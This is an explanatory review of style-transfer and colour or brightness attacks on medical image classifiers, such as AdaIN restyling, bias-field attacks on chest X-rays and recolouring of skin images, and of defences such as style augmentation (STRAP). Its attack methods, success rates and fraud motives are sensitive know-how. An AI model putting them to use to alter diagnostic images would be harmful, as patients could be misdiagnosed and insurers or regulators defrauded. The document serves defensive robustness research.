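# Defences against style-transfer attacks on medical image classifiers

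## What a style-transfer attack does to a medical image

A style-transfer attack deliberately changes the colour, texture or contrast of a medical image, but not the anatomy it shows, to make a diagnostic program give a wrong answer where a clinician would still give the right one. The attack may make a tissue slide pinker or change the grain of a chest X-ray, and the program may then miss a tumour or report one that is not there. The name comes from style transfer, a family of algorithms that give one picture the look of another. Early work used them to make photographs look like famous paintings.

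The classifiers are mostly convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which sort images into classes such as "melanoma" and "benign mole". Developers can defend such a network by training it on restyled images, training it on the styles that harm it most, cleaning each image before classification, flagging suspicious images for a clinician, or protecting the image file. Hardly anyone has tested these defences against a deliberate style attack on a medical classifier. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from unintended differences between hospitals (domain shift), random restyling, and attacks that target photographs or use pixel noise.

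### Content and style inside a network

A CNN classifies an image in stages. Its first layer slides a set of small filters across the image. Each filter responds strongly to a certain pattern, such as an edge or a patch of pink, and the map of its responses is called a feature map, or channel. The next layer applies further filters to those maps, so later channels respond to larger and more complex patterns. A final stage turns the last maps into one score per diagnosis, and the program reports the diagnosis with the highest score. In training, an algorithm adjusts the filters until the scores agree with the known diagnoses for a large set of images.

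Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, showed that these feature maps hold two kinds of information that an algorithm can largely separate. They tried to rebuild an image from the responses of a CNN trained to recognise objects, using one layer at a time. The low layers produced an almost perfect copy. The higher layers preserved the objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixel values, and they took those higher-layer responses as the content of the image.

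For style they needed a description that ignores position. They used the Gram matrix, which has one entry for every pair of channels in a layer:

G_ij = sum over all positions k of F_ik × F_jk

Here F_ik is the response of channel i at position k. If a channel for pink and a channel for fine grain tend to respond at the same places, their entry in the matrix is large, wherever those places are in the image. The matrix therefore records which patterns occur together and how strongly, but not their layout.

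To restyle a photograph, Gatys and colleagues started from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce a weighted sum of two errors, the mismatch in content with the photograph and the mismatch in Gram matrices with a painting. They used this method to render a view of the Tübingen riverfront in the styles of Turner, van Gogh and Munch. They acknowledged that content and style do not separate completely, and that usually no image matches both perfectly. Restyling a mammogram may therefore change its content enough to remove the sign of disease.

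The meaning of "style" depends on the kind of image. On tissue slides, it is mainly the colour produced by the two standard dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. This colour varies between hospitals with their reagents, protocols and scanners. In magnetic resonance imaging, *MR-contrast-aware image-to-image translations with generative adversarial networks* treats style as the contrast between tissues, which the operator controls through the scan's timing settings. In ultrasound, style is the look a particular device gives its images.

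### Adaptive instance normalisation

The Gram-matrix method takes minutes per image even on fast hardware. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (Huang and Belongie, 2017) replaced the gradual adjustment with a single pass through a network, which is nearly a thousand times faster. This method, AdaIN, is the most common style-transfer step in work on medical images.

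Huang and Belongie's method rests on the claim that the mean and spread of each channel are enough to capture style, without the full Gram matrix. They tested this on instance normalisation, an existing technique that gives every channel the same mean and spread in every image. Other researchers had attributed its success in style transfer to the removal of contrast differences. But the technique kept its advantage when Huang and Belongie gave all their training images the same contrast beforehand, and lost most of it when they gave the images roughly the same style. The technique therefore seems to remove style, so replacing an image's channel means and spreads with those of another image should give it a new style.

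AdaIN does that in four steps. The first layers of a fixed, pre-trained CNN turn the content image and the style image into feature maps. For each channel, the algorithm computes the mean m and the spread s (the standard deviation) over all positions, once for each image. It then replaces every value x in the content image's channel according to the formula

output = s_style × (x − m_content) / s_content + m_style

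and a second network, the decoder, turns the new feature maps back into a picture. Huang and Belongie trained the decoder on roughly 80,000 photographs and as many paintings. The formula itself has nothing to learn, since all four statistics come straight from the two images. That is why it accepts any style image, including one that nobody used in training.

If one channel has mean 2 and spread 1 in the content image, and mean 5 and spread 3 in the style image, then a position with the value 3 lies one spread above the content mean ((3 − 2) / 1 = 1). The algorithm multiplies this 1 by the style spread, 3, and adds the style mean, 5, which gives 8. In the same way, a value of 2 becomes 5, and a value of 1 becomes 2. The positions keep their order from lowest to highest, so a border between two tissues remains in the same place. But the channel's values are now higher and vary more widely,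 as they do in the style image. The algorithm repeats this for hundreds of channels.

Most implementations add a stylisation coefficient, usually written α, which runs from 0 to 1 and blends the old features with the new:

blended value = (1 − α) × old value + α × AdaIN output

The features are unchanged at α = 0 and fully restyled at α = 1. At α = 0.5, the value of 3 in the example becomes 5.5 instead of 8. An attacker can raise α for a stronger effect on the classifier or lower it for a more natural look. Medical and biological studies have so far used α mostly in training. *Contrastive learning-based pretraining improves representation and transferability of diabetic retinopathy classification models* restyled photographs of the retina with a collection of 79,433 paintings at α = 1. The choice of α may not matter much for training, since *Towards generalization for Caenorhabditis elegans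 detection*, a study of worms under the microscope, found no significant difference between α = 1 and α = 0.5.

AdaIN was developed on photographs and paintings, and it does not always work well on medical images. *Stylizing ViT* (2026) compared it with other style-transfer methods after retraining each one on medical datasets, and reported that the older methods either failed to transfer the style reliably or severely distorted the anatomy. The paper was promoting a new method, so this result should be treated with some caution, but it is consistent with the warning from Gatys and his co-authors that the separation of style from content is never complete.

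### Three ways to use restyling

An attacker, or a defender imitating one, can restyle an image at random, search for the most harmful style, or use a trained generator.

Random restyling applies an arbitrary style to an image. It is mainly a training method, known as style augmentation, but it can cause errors even when it isn't meant to. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023) found this with photographs in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer*. They used restyled copies of each photograph to compute pixel noise intended to mislead classifiers they had no access to. The restyled copies could mislead the classifier by themselves, which interfered with the computation. Ge and colleagues therefore retrained the style network until several classifiers still recognised its output, then blended the copies with the original. Their final attack images are the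 original photographs with only bounded noise added, so despite the title this is not a style-transfer attack in the sense used here.

A style-transfer attack is more dangerous when the attacker searches for the style, adjusting its parameters (channel means and spreads, amounts of dye, a colour curve) in whatever direction raises the classifier's error. For photographs, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) introduced two attacks of this kind, one that recolours the picture and one that adds the texture of another. The clearest example in medicine is a defence. *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (2026) describes searching for the hardest dye colouring within the range that real hospitals produce, then training the model on the results.

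In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Segmentation Model via Transformation of Feature Statistics*, Lee, Ju and colleagues (2024) came closest to a feature-statistics attack on a medical classifier, but they attacked a segmentation network, which outlines organs on a computed tomography (CT) scan instead of naming a disease. They fed the scan through an encoder similar to AdaIN's, changed the texture statistics of the organs by chosen factors, and decoded the result. They compared their attack with three noise-based ones and had physicians assess the realism of the altered scans. Some factors made the scans too dark, and in places the method produced white noise and blurring, apparently because it mixed the pixel values of bone and organ.

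Lee and colleagues also added their altered scans to the training data. The segmentation score for the inferior vena cava, a large vein, rose from 0.535 to 0.641, and the scores for the two adrenal glands rose from zero to about 0.11. The gallbladder score fell from 0.180 to 0.163, and the scores for most other organs barely changed. The experiment tested data augmentation and did not show whether the retrained network would resist a new attack.

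The remaining approach is to train a generator, a network that alters medical images. *Medical Image Classification Attack Based on Texture Manipulation* (Gu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) combines two existing designs. The first, CycleGAN, learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs. One generator translates from the first collection to the second, another translates back, and training penalises them when the result differs from the original image. The second, AdvGAN, trains a generator to produce changes that make a chosen classifier err. Combining the two should alter an image's texture, keep its content similar and cause a wrong diagnosis. Once trained, such a generator needs only one pass per image.

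Gu and colleagues reasoned that noise attacks developed for photographs spread visible noise over the whole image and don't account for how heavily medical classifiers rely on texture. They presented their own attack at a 2024 pattern-recognition conference, having tested it on chest X-rays and on dermoscopy images (close-up photographs of the skin) of melanoma. In the abstract, they claim that it outperforms other state-of-the-art attacks on both, but they give no success rates and don't mention testing it against a defence or having clinicians read the altered images. The abstract is therefore only weak evidence of how strong such an attack is, and it doesn't show what would stop one.

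Other studies of this kind are hard to find. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tabulates more than fifty studies of attacks on medical models, and only one, a 2024 attack on CT images, uses AdaIN. The survey lists it under classification, but it matches the segmentation attack by Lee and colleagues. The table also includes two similar attacks. One alters the exposure of retinal photographs. The other gives chest X-rays a bias field, a smooth unevenness in brightness of the kind that faulty acquisition can cause. *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging* (2024) reports that the bias-field attack transferred to other classifiers better than the attacks its inventors compared it with.

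The newer attacks of 2025 and 2026 go in other directions:

- Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *CoRPA*, generate chest X-rays from altered clinical concepts, which changes the content.
- *Prompt2Perturb (P2P)* uses a text-guided image generator to put subtle low-frequency noise into breast ultrasound.
- Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, concentrate their changes on the lesion.
- Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral-Spatial Dependencies and Multiscale Features*, exploit dependencies between neighbouring pixels in images with many colour bands.

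As far as the published record shows, there is only one style attack on a medical image classifier and one on a medical image segmentation model.

### Why restyling escapes a pixel budget

Nearly all research on attacks and defences in medical imaging concerns pixel-bounded noise. The attacker adds a pattern δ to the image x and may change no pixel by more than a small budget ε. Within that limit, the attacker looks for the pattern that maximises the classifier's error:

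maximise error(x + δ), subject to |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes standard methods that range from a single computed step in the direction that raises the error to many small steps, all keeping the image within the budget. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) cites earlier experiments in which such attacks can be seen to reduce accuracy on medical images from above 87% to almost zero. Random noise, which isn't computed this way, has a smaller effect, but it still reduced the accuracy of skin classifiers by up to 23.75% in *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*.

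A restyled image can exceed the per-pixel budget almost everywhere and still look ordinary. If the budget is 8 grey levels out of 255, brightening a whole X-ray by 30 levels exceeds it at almost every pixel, but a radiologist sees a slightly brighter film. Moving each pixel up or down by 30 levels at random produces an image that is equally far from the original by the per-pixel measure but looks ruined. The measure doesn't capture whether neighbouring pixels change together, and human vision depends heavily on that.

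Attacks on photographs can change colours while the image still looks natural. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) attributes this to changing pixels in groups, which people notice less than scattered changes, and describes an earlier attack that changes all pixels of one colour to the same new colour. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) limits its recolouring to ranges that people perceive as natural. Luo and colleagues report a structural similarity of 0.73 for their 2026 attack, which applies artistic styles to general images; a score of 1 would mean identical to the original.

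Many defences assume a small ε. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 grey levels has not been trained on a change of 30, however harmless the larger change looks. Shamsabadi and colleagues found that their recolouring attack survived defences better than the bounded attacks they compared it with. They tested it on photographs and had an interest in their own attack doing well, but the reasoning does not depend on what the image shows.

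### When restyling counts as an attack

Small bounded noise cannot add or remove a tumour, so the correct diagnosis stays the same. Restyling is not limited by a pixel budget and does not guarantee this. It counts as an attack on the classifier only if a competent clinician would read the altered image as before while the classifier's answer changes. *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes attacks that preserve whether an image is healthy or diseased from manipulations that insert or remove signs of disease.

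Differences in staining between laboratories can change a slide's colours without removing the diagnostic information. *StainNet* trained a classifier on 40,000 patches of tissue slides from a medical centre in Nijmegen and tested it on 10,000 patches from one in Utrecht, where it reached an AUROC of 0.685. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Recolouring the Utrecht patches to match the Nijmegen ones raised the same classifier's AUROC to 0.895. Recolouring cannot restore a tumour that is missing from an image, so the original Utrecht patches must have contained the diagnostic information. This is domain shift rather than an attack, but it gives an idea of how much a change of colour can harm a classifier's performance while the disease remains visible.

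By contrast, in *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018) trained a CycleGAN on mammograms from cancer patients and healthy women, and it learned to insert and remove the malignant features themselves. After a test with three radiologists, they concluded that a substantial proportion of such images, at small size, would lead to misdiagnosis. A classifier that reports cancer in an image with inserted malignant features is correct about what the image shows. Making the classifier more robust to style would not help, because the image itself misrepresents the patient.

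CycleGAN is also half of the attack by Gu et al., and the same algorithm can be harmless or harmful. *Generative Adversarial Networks in Digital Pathology* explains that CycleGAN can change texture as well as colour, and that it learns whatever distinguishes its two collections of images. If the collections differ only in their dyes, it learns the dyes, but if one also contains more disease, the generator may learn disease as part of the style.

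It is often unclear which of these two cases an altered image belongs to. In breast ultrasound, *UI-Styler* (2025) shows older restyling methods altering the tumour region, so that the same scan came out differently depending on which device's look the method imposed. The comparison again favours the paper's own method and rests on selected pictures. Still, a style attack's success rate is hard to interpret until clinicians have read the altered images, because some of the "errors" may be correct answers about a changed tumour.

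### What the attacker knows, and why anyone would do it

Most published attacks on medical image models assume that the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute exactly how each change to an image affects the diagnosis. A milder variant needs the model only to train a generator, which then works without it. Dong and colleagues regard both settings as idealised and consider settings where the attacker knows less to be closer to practice.

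An attacker who sees only the model's outputs can submit many slightly different images and use the changes in the scores to estimate how to alter the image, or train an imitation of the model on its outputs. An attacker who can't see the outputs can train a substitute on similar data, design the attack against it and hope that the attack also works on the target. Bortsova and colleagues measured how well this works for pixel noise on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lymph nodes. Attacks could carry over far better when both models had first been trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and carried over considerably worse when the models had learned from different medical data. They advise hospitals against relying only on standard networks and public datasets, and against publishing design details.

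Keeping medical data private is not enough to prevent adversarial attacks. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that noise patterns built from ordinary photographs, without any medical images, still worked against medical classifiers. There seem to be no comparable measurements for restyling medical images.

The attacker also needs an opportunity to alter the image. This can come during acquisition, and researchers have attacked ultrasound through the settings that turn raw signals into a picture. Images are also exposed during storage and transfer. Bortsova and her co-authors point to old file standards with security gaps and to an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images openly accessible on over 2,000 servers. Some attackers would not need to break in, because they already work inside the health system.

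That last group's motive is money, the motive the literature stresses most. Bortsova and colleagues cite an estimate that fraud and error consume 6.19% of health spending worldwide, or about $455 billion based on 2013 figures. A provider paid per treatment could alter images to justify a procedure or referral, and an insurer could alter them to justify refusing a claim. A company could make a drug or device look effective to a regulator. Dong and colleagues add unfair competition and terrorism as possible future motives. A fraudulent provider has reason to prefer an altered image to a false billing code because the fraud may be harder to detect. The diagnosis comes from the software, and the scan on file still looks like an ordinary scan of the right patient.

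## Why diagnostic CNNs depend on colour and texture

Restyling an image can change its diagnosis only if the classifier uses colour and texture. The best-known evidence that CNNs do so comes from photographs of everyday objects. Later experiments have weakened the original claim but also produced one of the few direct comparisons with medical images.

### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether CNNs recognise objects by shape or by texture. Both indicate the same object in ordinary photographs, so the researchers used the style-transfer method of Gatys and colleagues to give a photograph of one object the texture of another. A typical image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

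They produced 1,280 such images from 16 categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Four CNNs trained on ImageNet classified the same images. The measure, now usually called shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = correct shape decisions / (correct shape decisions + correct texture decisions)

People chose the shape in 95.9% of these decisions. The networks' figures were 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture.

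One proposed explanation is that training favours any feature that separates the classes, so if fur is enough to identify a cat, nothing pushes the network to learn a cat's shape. Small patches of surface separate the ImageNet classes surprisingly well. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to contain an object's outline, had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary photographs.

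"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" also reports an experiment that is closer to a style attack. It used AdaIN to repaint the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, then tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on them. Top-five accuracy was 92.9% on the original photographs and 16.4% on the repainted ones, even though the styles were not selected to cause errors and the outlines of the objects mostly survived. Training the same architecture on the repainted photographs raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%, which made this a popular method of style augmentation.

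### What the critics found

Cue-conflict images contain much more texture than shape. In an image of a cat with elephant skin, style transfer spreads the skin texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the cat's outline occupies only part of it. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) made the background white without changing the network, and the shape bias of a ResNet-50 rose from 21.4% to 66.3%. When they also shrank the object to half its size, shape bias rose to 87.7%, although the network's predictions then matched either cue less often. In tests with simple artificial images, their networks preferred whichever feature covered more pixels and varied less, whether it was a colour, a shape or a texture.

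Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected to the forced choice between cues because a network may follow the more conspicuous cue when two conflict without needing that cue in ordinary images. They also suspected that the silhouette icons on the response screen had biased people towards shape. They instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

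Cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces weakened shape. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts. An edge-preserving smoothing filter weakened texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs under these conditions. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that each kept.

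| | Outline broken up | Parts broken up | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |

Burgert and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the networks depend on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. But the comparison is uneven, because by their measurements the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, whereas shuffling on the finer grid left only about 18% of the shape. A network that loses a fifth of its accuracy when half the texture is removed may well lose more when the rest is removed. They acknowledge that none of their methods removes a feature completely.

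Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticised both the test's images and its score. Style transfer carries parts of the texture image's shapes into the result and often leaves one cue unrecognisable. When they asked people to name the texture in cue-conflict images, agreement was poor (0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The shape-bias formula does not measure how accurately a network recognises either cue, so a network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score, 80%, as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The test also considers only a few preselected classes, so it can credit a network with an answer that was not its first choice.

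Kim and colleagues built a new test with separate, clearer images for shape and texture, and scored each network by how high it ranked the correct class among all its options. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the old test. Some of this balance comes from the design, because people recognise half of the categories mainly by shape and the other half mainly by texture. The result still shows that the network can use either cue when the cue is clear.

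The claim that CNNs have a built-in preference for texture has therefore not held up well. But the networks still react to changes of style that people hardly notice. Smoothing the texture reduced people's accuracy by about 2% and the basic ResNet-50's by about 20%. Removing the colour reduced people's accuracy by almost nothing and the network's by nearly 8%. The critics' results also don't contradict the finding that matters most to someone planning a style attack, which is that the networks' accuracy collapses on repainted photographs.

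### Medical classifiers rely on colour

Results on photographs of cats and aeroplanes are a poor guide to results on tissue slides. Burgert and colleagues repeated their test on five medical datasets, which covered colorectal tissue, blood cells, skin lesions, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each dataset and rescaled the results so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the accuracy on unaltered images.

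Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the datasets. The exception was the chest X-rays, which have no colour. Smoothing the texture moderately reduced accuracy on images of tissue and blood cells but had little effect on images of skin and retina. Breaking up the shapes also reduced accuracy, but generally less than it did with photographs. On average, the medical networks depended more on colour than the networks for ordinary photographs did.

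This evidence about style attacks is indirect. Greyscale conversion removes colour information, while an attacker would replace it with misleading information, which may do a different amount of damage. The networks also weren't pretrained on ImageNet, as many medical classifiers are. Still, the results suggest that a classifier for tissue or blood cells is probably exposed to changes in both colour and texture, and one for skin lesions mainly to changes in colour. For X-rays, the attacker has to work with brightness, contrast and grain.

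### Colour and texture can be the diagnosis

A network that relies too much on style can be made to rely on shape instead. This does little harm when classifying photographs, because changing a cat's colour doesn't make it a different animal. In medicine, colour and texture are often part of the evidence, so a network that doesn't use them may be harder to attack but also less accurate at diagnosis.

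Skin lesions are the clearest example. Melanomas can contain brown, black, red, white and blue-grey areas, and the number of colours in a lesion is a warning sign. Dermatologists also look for the blue-white veil, a bluish patch under a whitish haze. A classifier trained to ignore hue would have trouble telling it from an ordinary brown patch. *Leveraging Adaptive Color Augmentation in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes colour as an important discriminative feature in images of skin lesions, so its method for varying colours in training controls how much colour and saturation can change.

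Lung disease can appear on CT as a texture. Honeycombing, a sign of advanced scarring, consists of clustered small air spaces with thick walls. The outline of the lung may look much the same with or without it, so a network that learned to ignore repeated small-scale patterns would miss this sign of disease.

Pathologists often depend on fine detail inside the cell nucleus. In papillary thyroid cancer, many nuclei look pale and empty because the material inside them seems to have cleared from the centre. A change in staining that darkens the nuclei, or smoothing that blurs them, can hide this sign, because the same pixels can carry both the style of a tissue image and the diagnostic evidence.

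Burgert and colleagues cite a similar warning from Lucieri and colleagues, who studied skin lesions and cautioned that making a medical network rely more on shape may be counterproductive. The better aim is a network that ignores only the variation that carries no diagnostic information. To identify that variation, a developer has to know how much an image's appearance can change while the patient's condition stays the same.

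### How appearance varies between clinics

In pathology, haematoxylin colours the nuclei blue-purple and eosin colours most of the rest of the tissue pink. The strength of each colour varies with the time in the dye bath and the thickness of the slice, and old slides fade. Dye absorbs light multiplicatively, so modest differences in its amount have large effects. Laboratories commonly cut slices 3 to 5 micrometres thick. If a spot in a 3-micrometre slice lets through 50% of the light at some wavelength, the same tissue at 5 micrometres lets through about 31%. Scanners also differ in lamp, sensor and colour processing. These variations largely explain the drop in AUROC between Nijmegen and Utrecht.

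In dermatology, the variation comes from the light and the camera. A household bulb has a colour temperature of about 2,700 kelvin and daylight about 6,500, so the same skin reflects much redder light under the bulb. Cameras compensate through white balance, which multiplies the red, green and blue channels by separate factors. If the camera's estimate of the light is wrong, the whole image takes on a colour cast. Dermatoscopes have their own lamps, which reduces the problem but does not remove it, because lamps and cameras also differ.

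Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, measured how much ordinary variation between photographs matters. They trained CNNs to distinguish melanoma from benign moles about as well as dermatologists, then tested them on routine clinical photographs that no attacker had altered. For 79 lesions from a remote dermatology service, the clinic had taken more than one picture in the same setting. The network gave inconsistent answers for 24 of them, or 30%. The pictures differed in angle and magnification as well as light, so this figure estimates sensitivity to how a photograph is taken overall, rather than to light alone.

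In chest X-rays, brightness can vary across the image for reasons unrelated to the patient. An X-ray tube emits less radiation towards one side of the beam than the other, and the difference over a large field can reach tens of per cent. Digital systems correct for much of this, but poor positioning or faulty calibration can leave shading called a bias field. Radiologists can usually ignore it because it is smooth.

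In CT, software settings also affect texture, so one set of measurements can yield two clearly different-looking images of the same anatomy. A scanner measures X-rays from many angles, then computes the slices using a filter the operator chooses, called the reconstruction kernel. A sharp kernel preserves both fine detail and grain, while a smooth one suppresses both. Noise also increases as slices get thinner, roughly with the inverse square root of the thickness if the dose and other settings are unchanged. A 1-millimetre slice is therefore about 2.2 times as noisy as a 5-millimetre one.

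### Two attacks that imitate clinical variation

An attacker can also use all these variations. Researchers have turned two of them, colour balance and uneven brightness, into attacks on diagnostic classifiers. Neither attack uses a style-transfer algorithm.

*Clinically Relevant Vulnerabilities of Deep Machine Learning Systems for Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2021), a dermatology letter, describes two attacks on Inception v3, a widely used CNN, in the task of telling melanoma from benign naevi (moles). One attack altered an image's colour balance and the other rotated the image, and both could make the network misclassify the lesion. Only the colour attack concerns style, since rotation moves the content.

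Healio's *Researchers find flaws in convolutional neural networks for melanoma diagnosis* (2020) reports that accuracy also differed between images from an iPhone, a Samsung device and a digital camera, and that a retrained model had similar weaknesses. The colour attack thus exaggerates a difference that clinics already produce by accident when they use different cameras. However, doctors use colour to diagnose melanoma, so a strong recolouring may change the correct diagnosis.

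The second attack has a fuller experimental record. Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, treated the altered X-ray as the product of a clean image and a brightness field:

altered image = clean image × bias field

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an attacker could search for the field with the same methods that produce pixel noise. Tian and colleagues tried this and fooled the classifier, but the resulting field looked like noise rather than uneven exposure. They therefore described the field by a polynomial in horizontal and vertical position, because such a polynomial changes gradually across the image. A flexible grid could stretch the field slightly for more local control. An algorithm adjusted both over ten steps to raise the classifier's error, with penalties for large coefficients and too much stretching.

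The attack was tested on three CNNs with accuracies of about 88% to 89%, using a collection of 5,863 chest X-rays that show either pneumonia or no disease. When the attacker had full access to the network, the attack succeeded on 38.7% of images against ResNet-50, 34.5% against DenseNet121 and 33.5% against MobileNet. Most of the noise attacks run for comparison succeeded on 94% to 100% of images, so requiring a smooth field evidently lowers the success rate a good deal.

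The order reversed when the attacks targeted a network other than the one that had guided them. The bias field then succeeded on 6% to 20% of images, and none of the noise attacks exceeded 2.6%. Tian and colleagues suggest that noise exploits peculiarities of one network, while a smooth field exposes a weakness that several networks share. In line with this explanation, success against ResNet-50 fell from 38.3% to 18.8% when they removed the lowest-degree terms of the polynomial, which describe the broadest changes in brightness. Removing terms also gave the search less to adjust, which may explain part of the drop.

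It is less certain whether the altered X-rays would go unnoticed in a hospital. Tian and colleagues judged the changes imperceptible in most cases, based on sample pictures and an automatic image-quality score, but did not report readings by radiologists. A polynomial of degree ten with a stretched grid can also produce shading that no real X-ray tube would. The experiment is good evidence that smooth changes in brightness can mislead these classifiers, but weaker evidence that faulty equipment would cause the same errors.

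### Shifts that happen and shifts that someone chooses

Unlike a new scanner, which affects the colours of every patient's images regardless of how the classifier responds, an attacker can choose colours for each image that cause an error.

Suppose that both draw on the same set of changes, for example ten kinds of lighting. Accuracy under natural shift is an average over images and lightings. Under attack, an image counts as correct only if the classifier is right in all ten, since the attacker needs only one failure:

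natural accuracy = average over images of (average over lightings of correct)

attacked accuracy = average over images of (minimum over lightings of correct)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum of a set of numbers is never larger than their average, so natural accuracy is an upper limit on attacked accuracy. The gap can be very wide. If the classifier misclassifies each image under exactly one of the ten lightings, and all ten are equally common, its natural accuracy is 90% and its attacked accuracy is zero.

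Young and colleagues found the same pattern in a milder form when they rotated and flipped skin images and changed their brightness and contrast. The median change in the predicted probability of melanoma was only 0.014. Yet in the set from the remote dermatology service, at least one change moved the prediction across the decision threshold for 16 of 101 lesions (15.8%). An average over all the changes would largely hide those lesions, but an attacker would look for them. Some of the changes were rotations and flips, so changing colour or brightness alone may affect a smaller share of lesions.

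The upper limit assumes that the attack and the new hospital change images within the same range. Images from a new hospital may also be blurred or show a different mix of patients. An attacker who can only adjust colour cannot reproduce those differences, so accuracy at the hospital could be lower than accuracy under attack. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can find the worst change. Attackers who must work through a substitute network often miss it, as the lower success of the transferred bias fields shows.

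Even within the shared range, a defence can raise average accuracy without improving worst-case accuracy. If it reduces the failures from three of ten lightings per image to one, accuracy under natural shift rises from 70% to 90%, but an attacker who can choose the lighting still succeeds on every image.

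## Training on randomly restyled images

A developer cannot know which style an attacker will choose. Style augmentation addresses this by training the classifier on many styles so that it does not rely on any one of them. The medical evidence for it comes mostly from studies of domain shift between hospitals or scanners. One team also restyled its test slides at random, and another used pixel noise to attack networks designed for street photographs. None of these experiments involved an attacker who searched for the most harmful style.

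### The procedure and its assumption

The developer first chooses a collection of style images, such as paintings. An algorithm, usually AdaIN, gives each training image the style of one drawn at random. The restyled image keeps the diagnosis of the original, so a tumour slide in the colours of a seascape still counts as "tumour". The developer then trains the network on the restyled images, either alone or together with the originals, to

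minimise the average, over images x and random styles s, of error(x restyled with s, diagnosis of x)

If tumours and healthy tissue both appear in every colour, colour no longer helps the classifier tell them apart, so training favours features that restyling leaves unchanged.

Keeping the original diagnosis as the label for a restyled image makes sense only if style carries no diagnostic information. Restyling could, for example, turn a melanoma's blue-white veil brown, which removes a sign of melanoma, but the image would still be labelled melanoma in training.

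### STRAP: tissue slides in the style of paintings

Yamashita, Long and colleagues (2021) ran the fullest medical test of this procedure in *Learning domain-agnostic visual representation for computational pathology using medically-irrelevant style transfer augmentation*, and called their version STRAP. Their main task was to distinguish two genetic subtypes of colorectal cancer, which differ in whether certain short, repeated stretches of DNA are stable. They trained a MobileNetV2, pretrained on ImageNet, on 66,578 tiles (small squares cut from slides) from 100 patients at one institution, half with each subtype. They tested it on 99,904 tiles from 100 other patients, whose slides came from 18 institutions with various scanners and protocols. The network scored each tile, and each patient's score was the average across their tiles.

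They restyled the training tiles with AdaIN at α = 1 and trained only on the results. Before restyling, they enlarged the tiles and shrank the style images to protect the geometry of the tissue. The styles came from 79,433 paintings, from 60,000 photographs of everyday subjects, or from the training institution's own tissue tiles in their original colours. They compared these networks with others trained using stain augmentation or stain normalisation, which recolours every slide to match one reference.

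They also restyled a second copy of the test set at random with the photographs and tested four of the networks on it. The table gives the average AUROC over four training runs.

| Training method | Original test slides | Restyled test slides | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting styles | 0.876 | 0.830 | 0.046 |
| Tissue styles | 0.822 | 0.711 | 0.111 |
| Stain augmentation | 0.814 | 0.726 | 0.088 |
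| Stain normalisation | 0.765 | 0.633 | 0.132 |

(The drops are the differences between the two columns. For stain augmentation, the paper prints 0.084.)

On the original slides, the network trained on painting styles did significantly better than networks trained with stain augmentation or normalisation. However, the significance tests compare training runs on the same 100 test patients, so they don't measure how much the result would vary with other patients. A second experiment, in which Yamashita and colleagues trained on slides from the 18 institutions instead, gives some idea of this variation. The painting-style network had an AUROC of 0.847 (95% confidence interval 0.741 to 0.932), and its lead over the stain-augmentation network, which had an AUROC of 0.816, was no longer significant.

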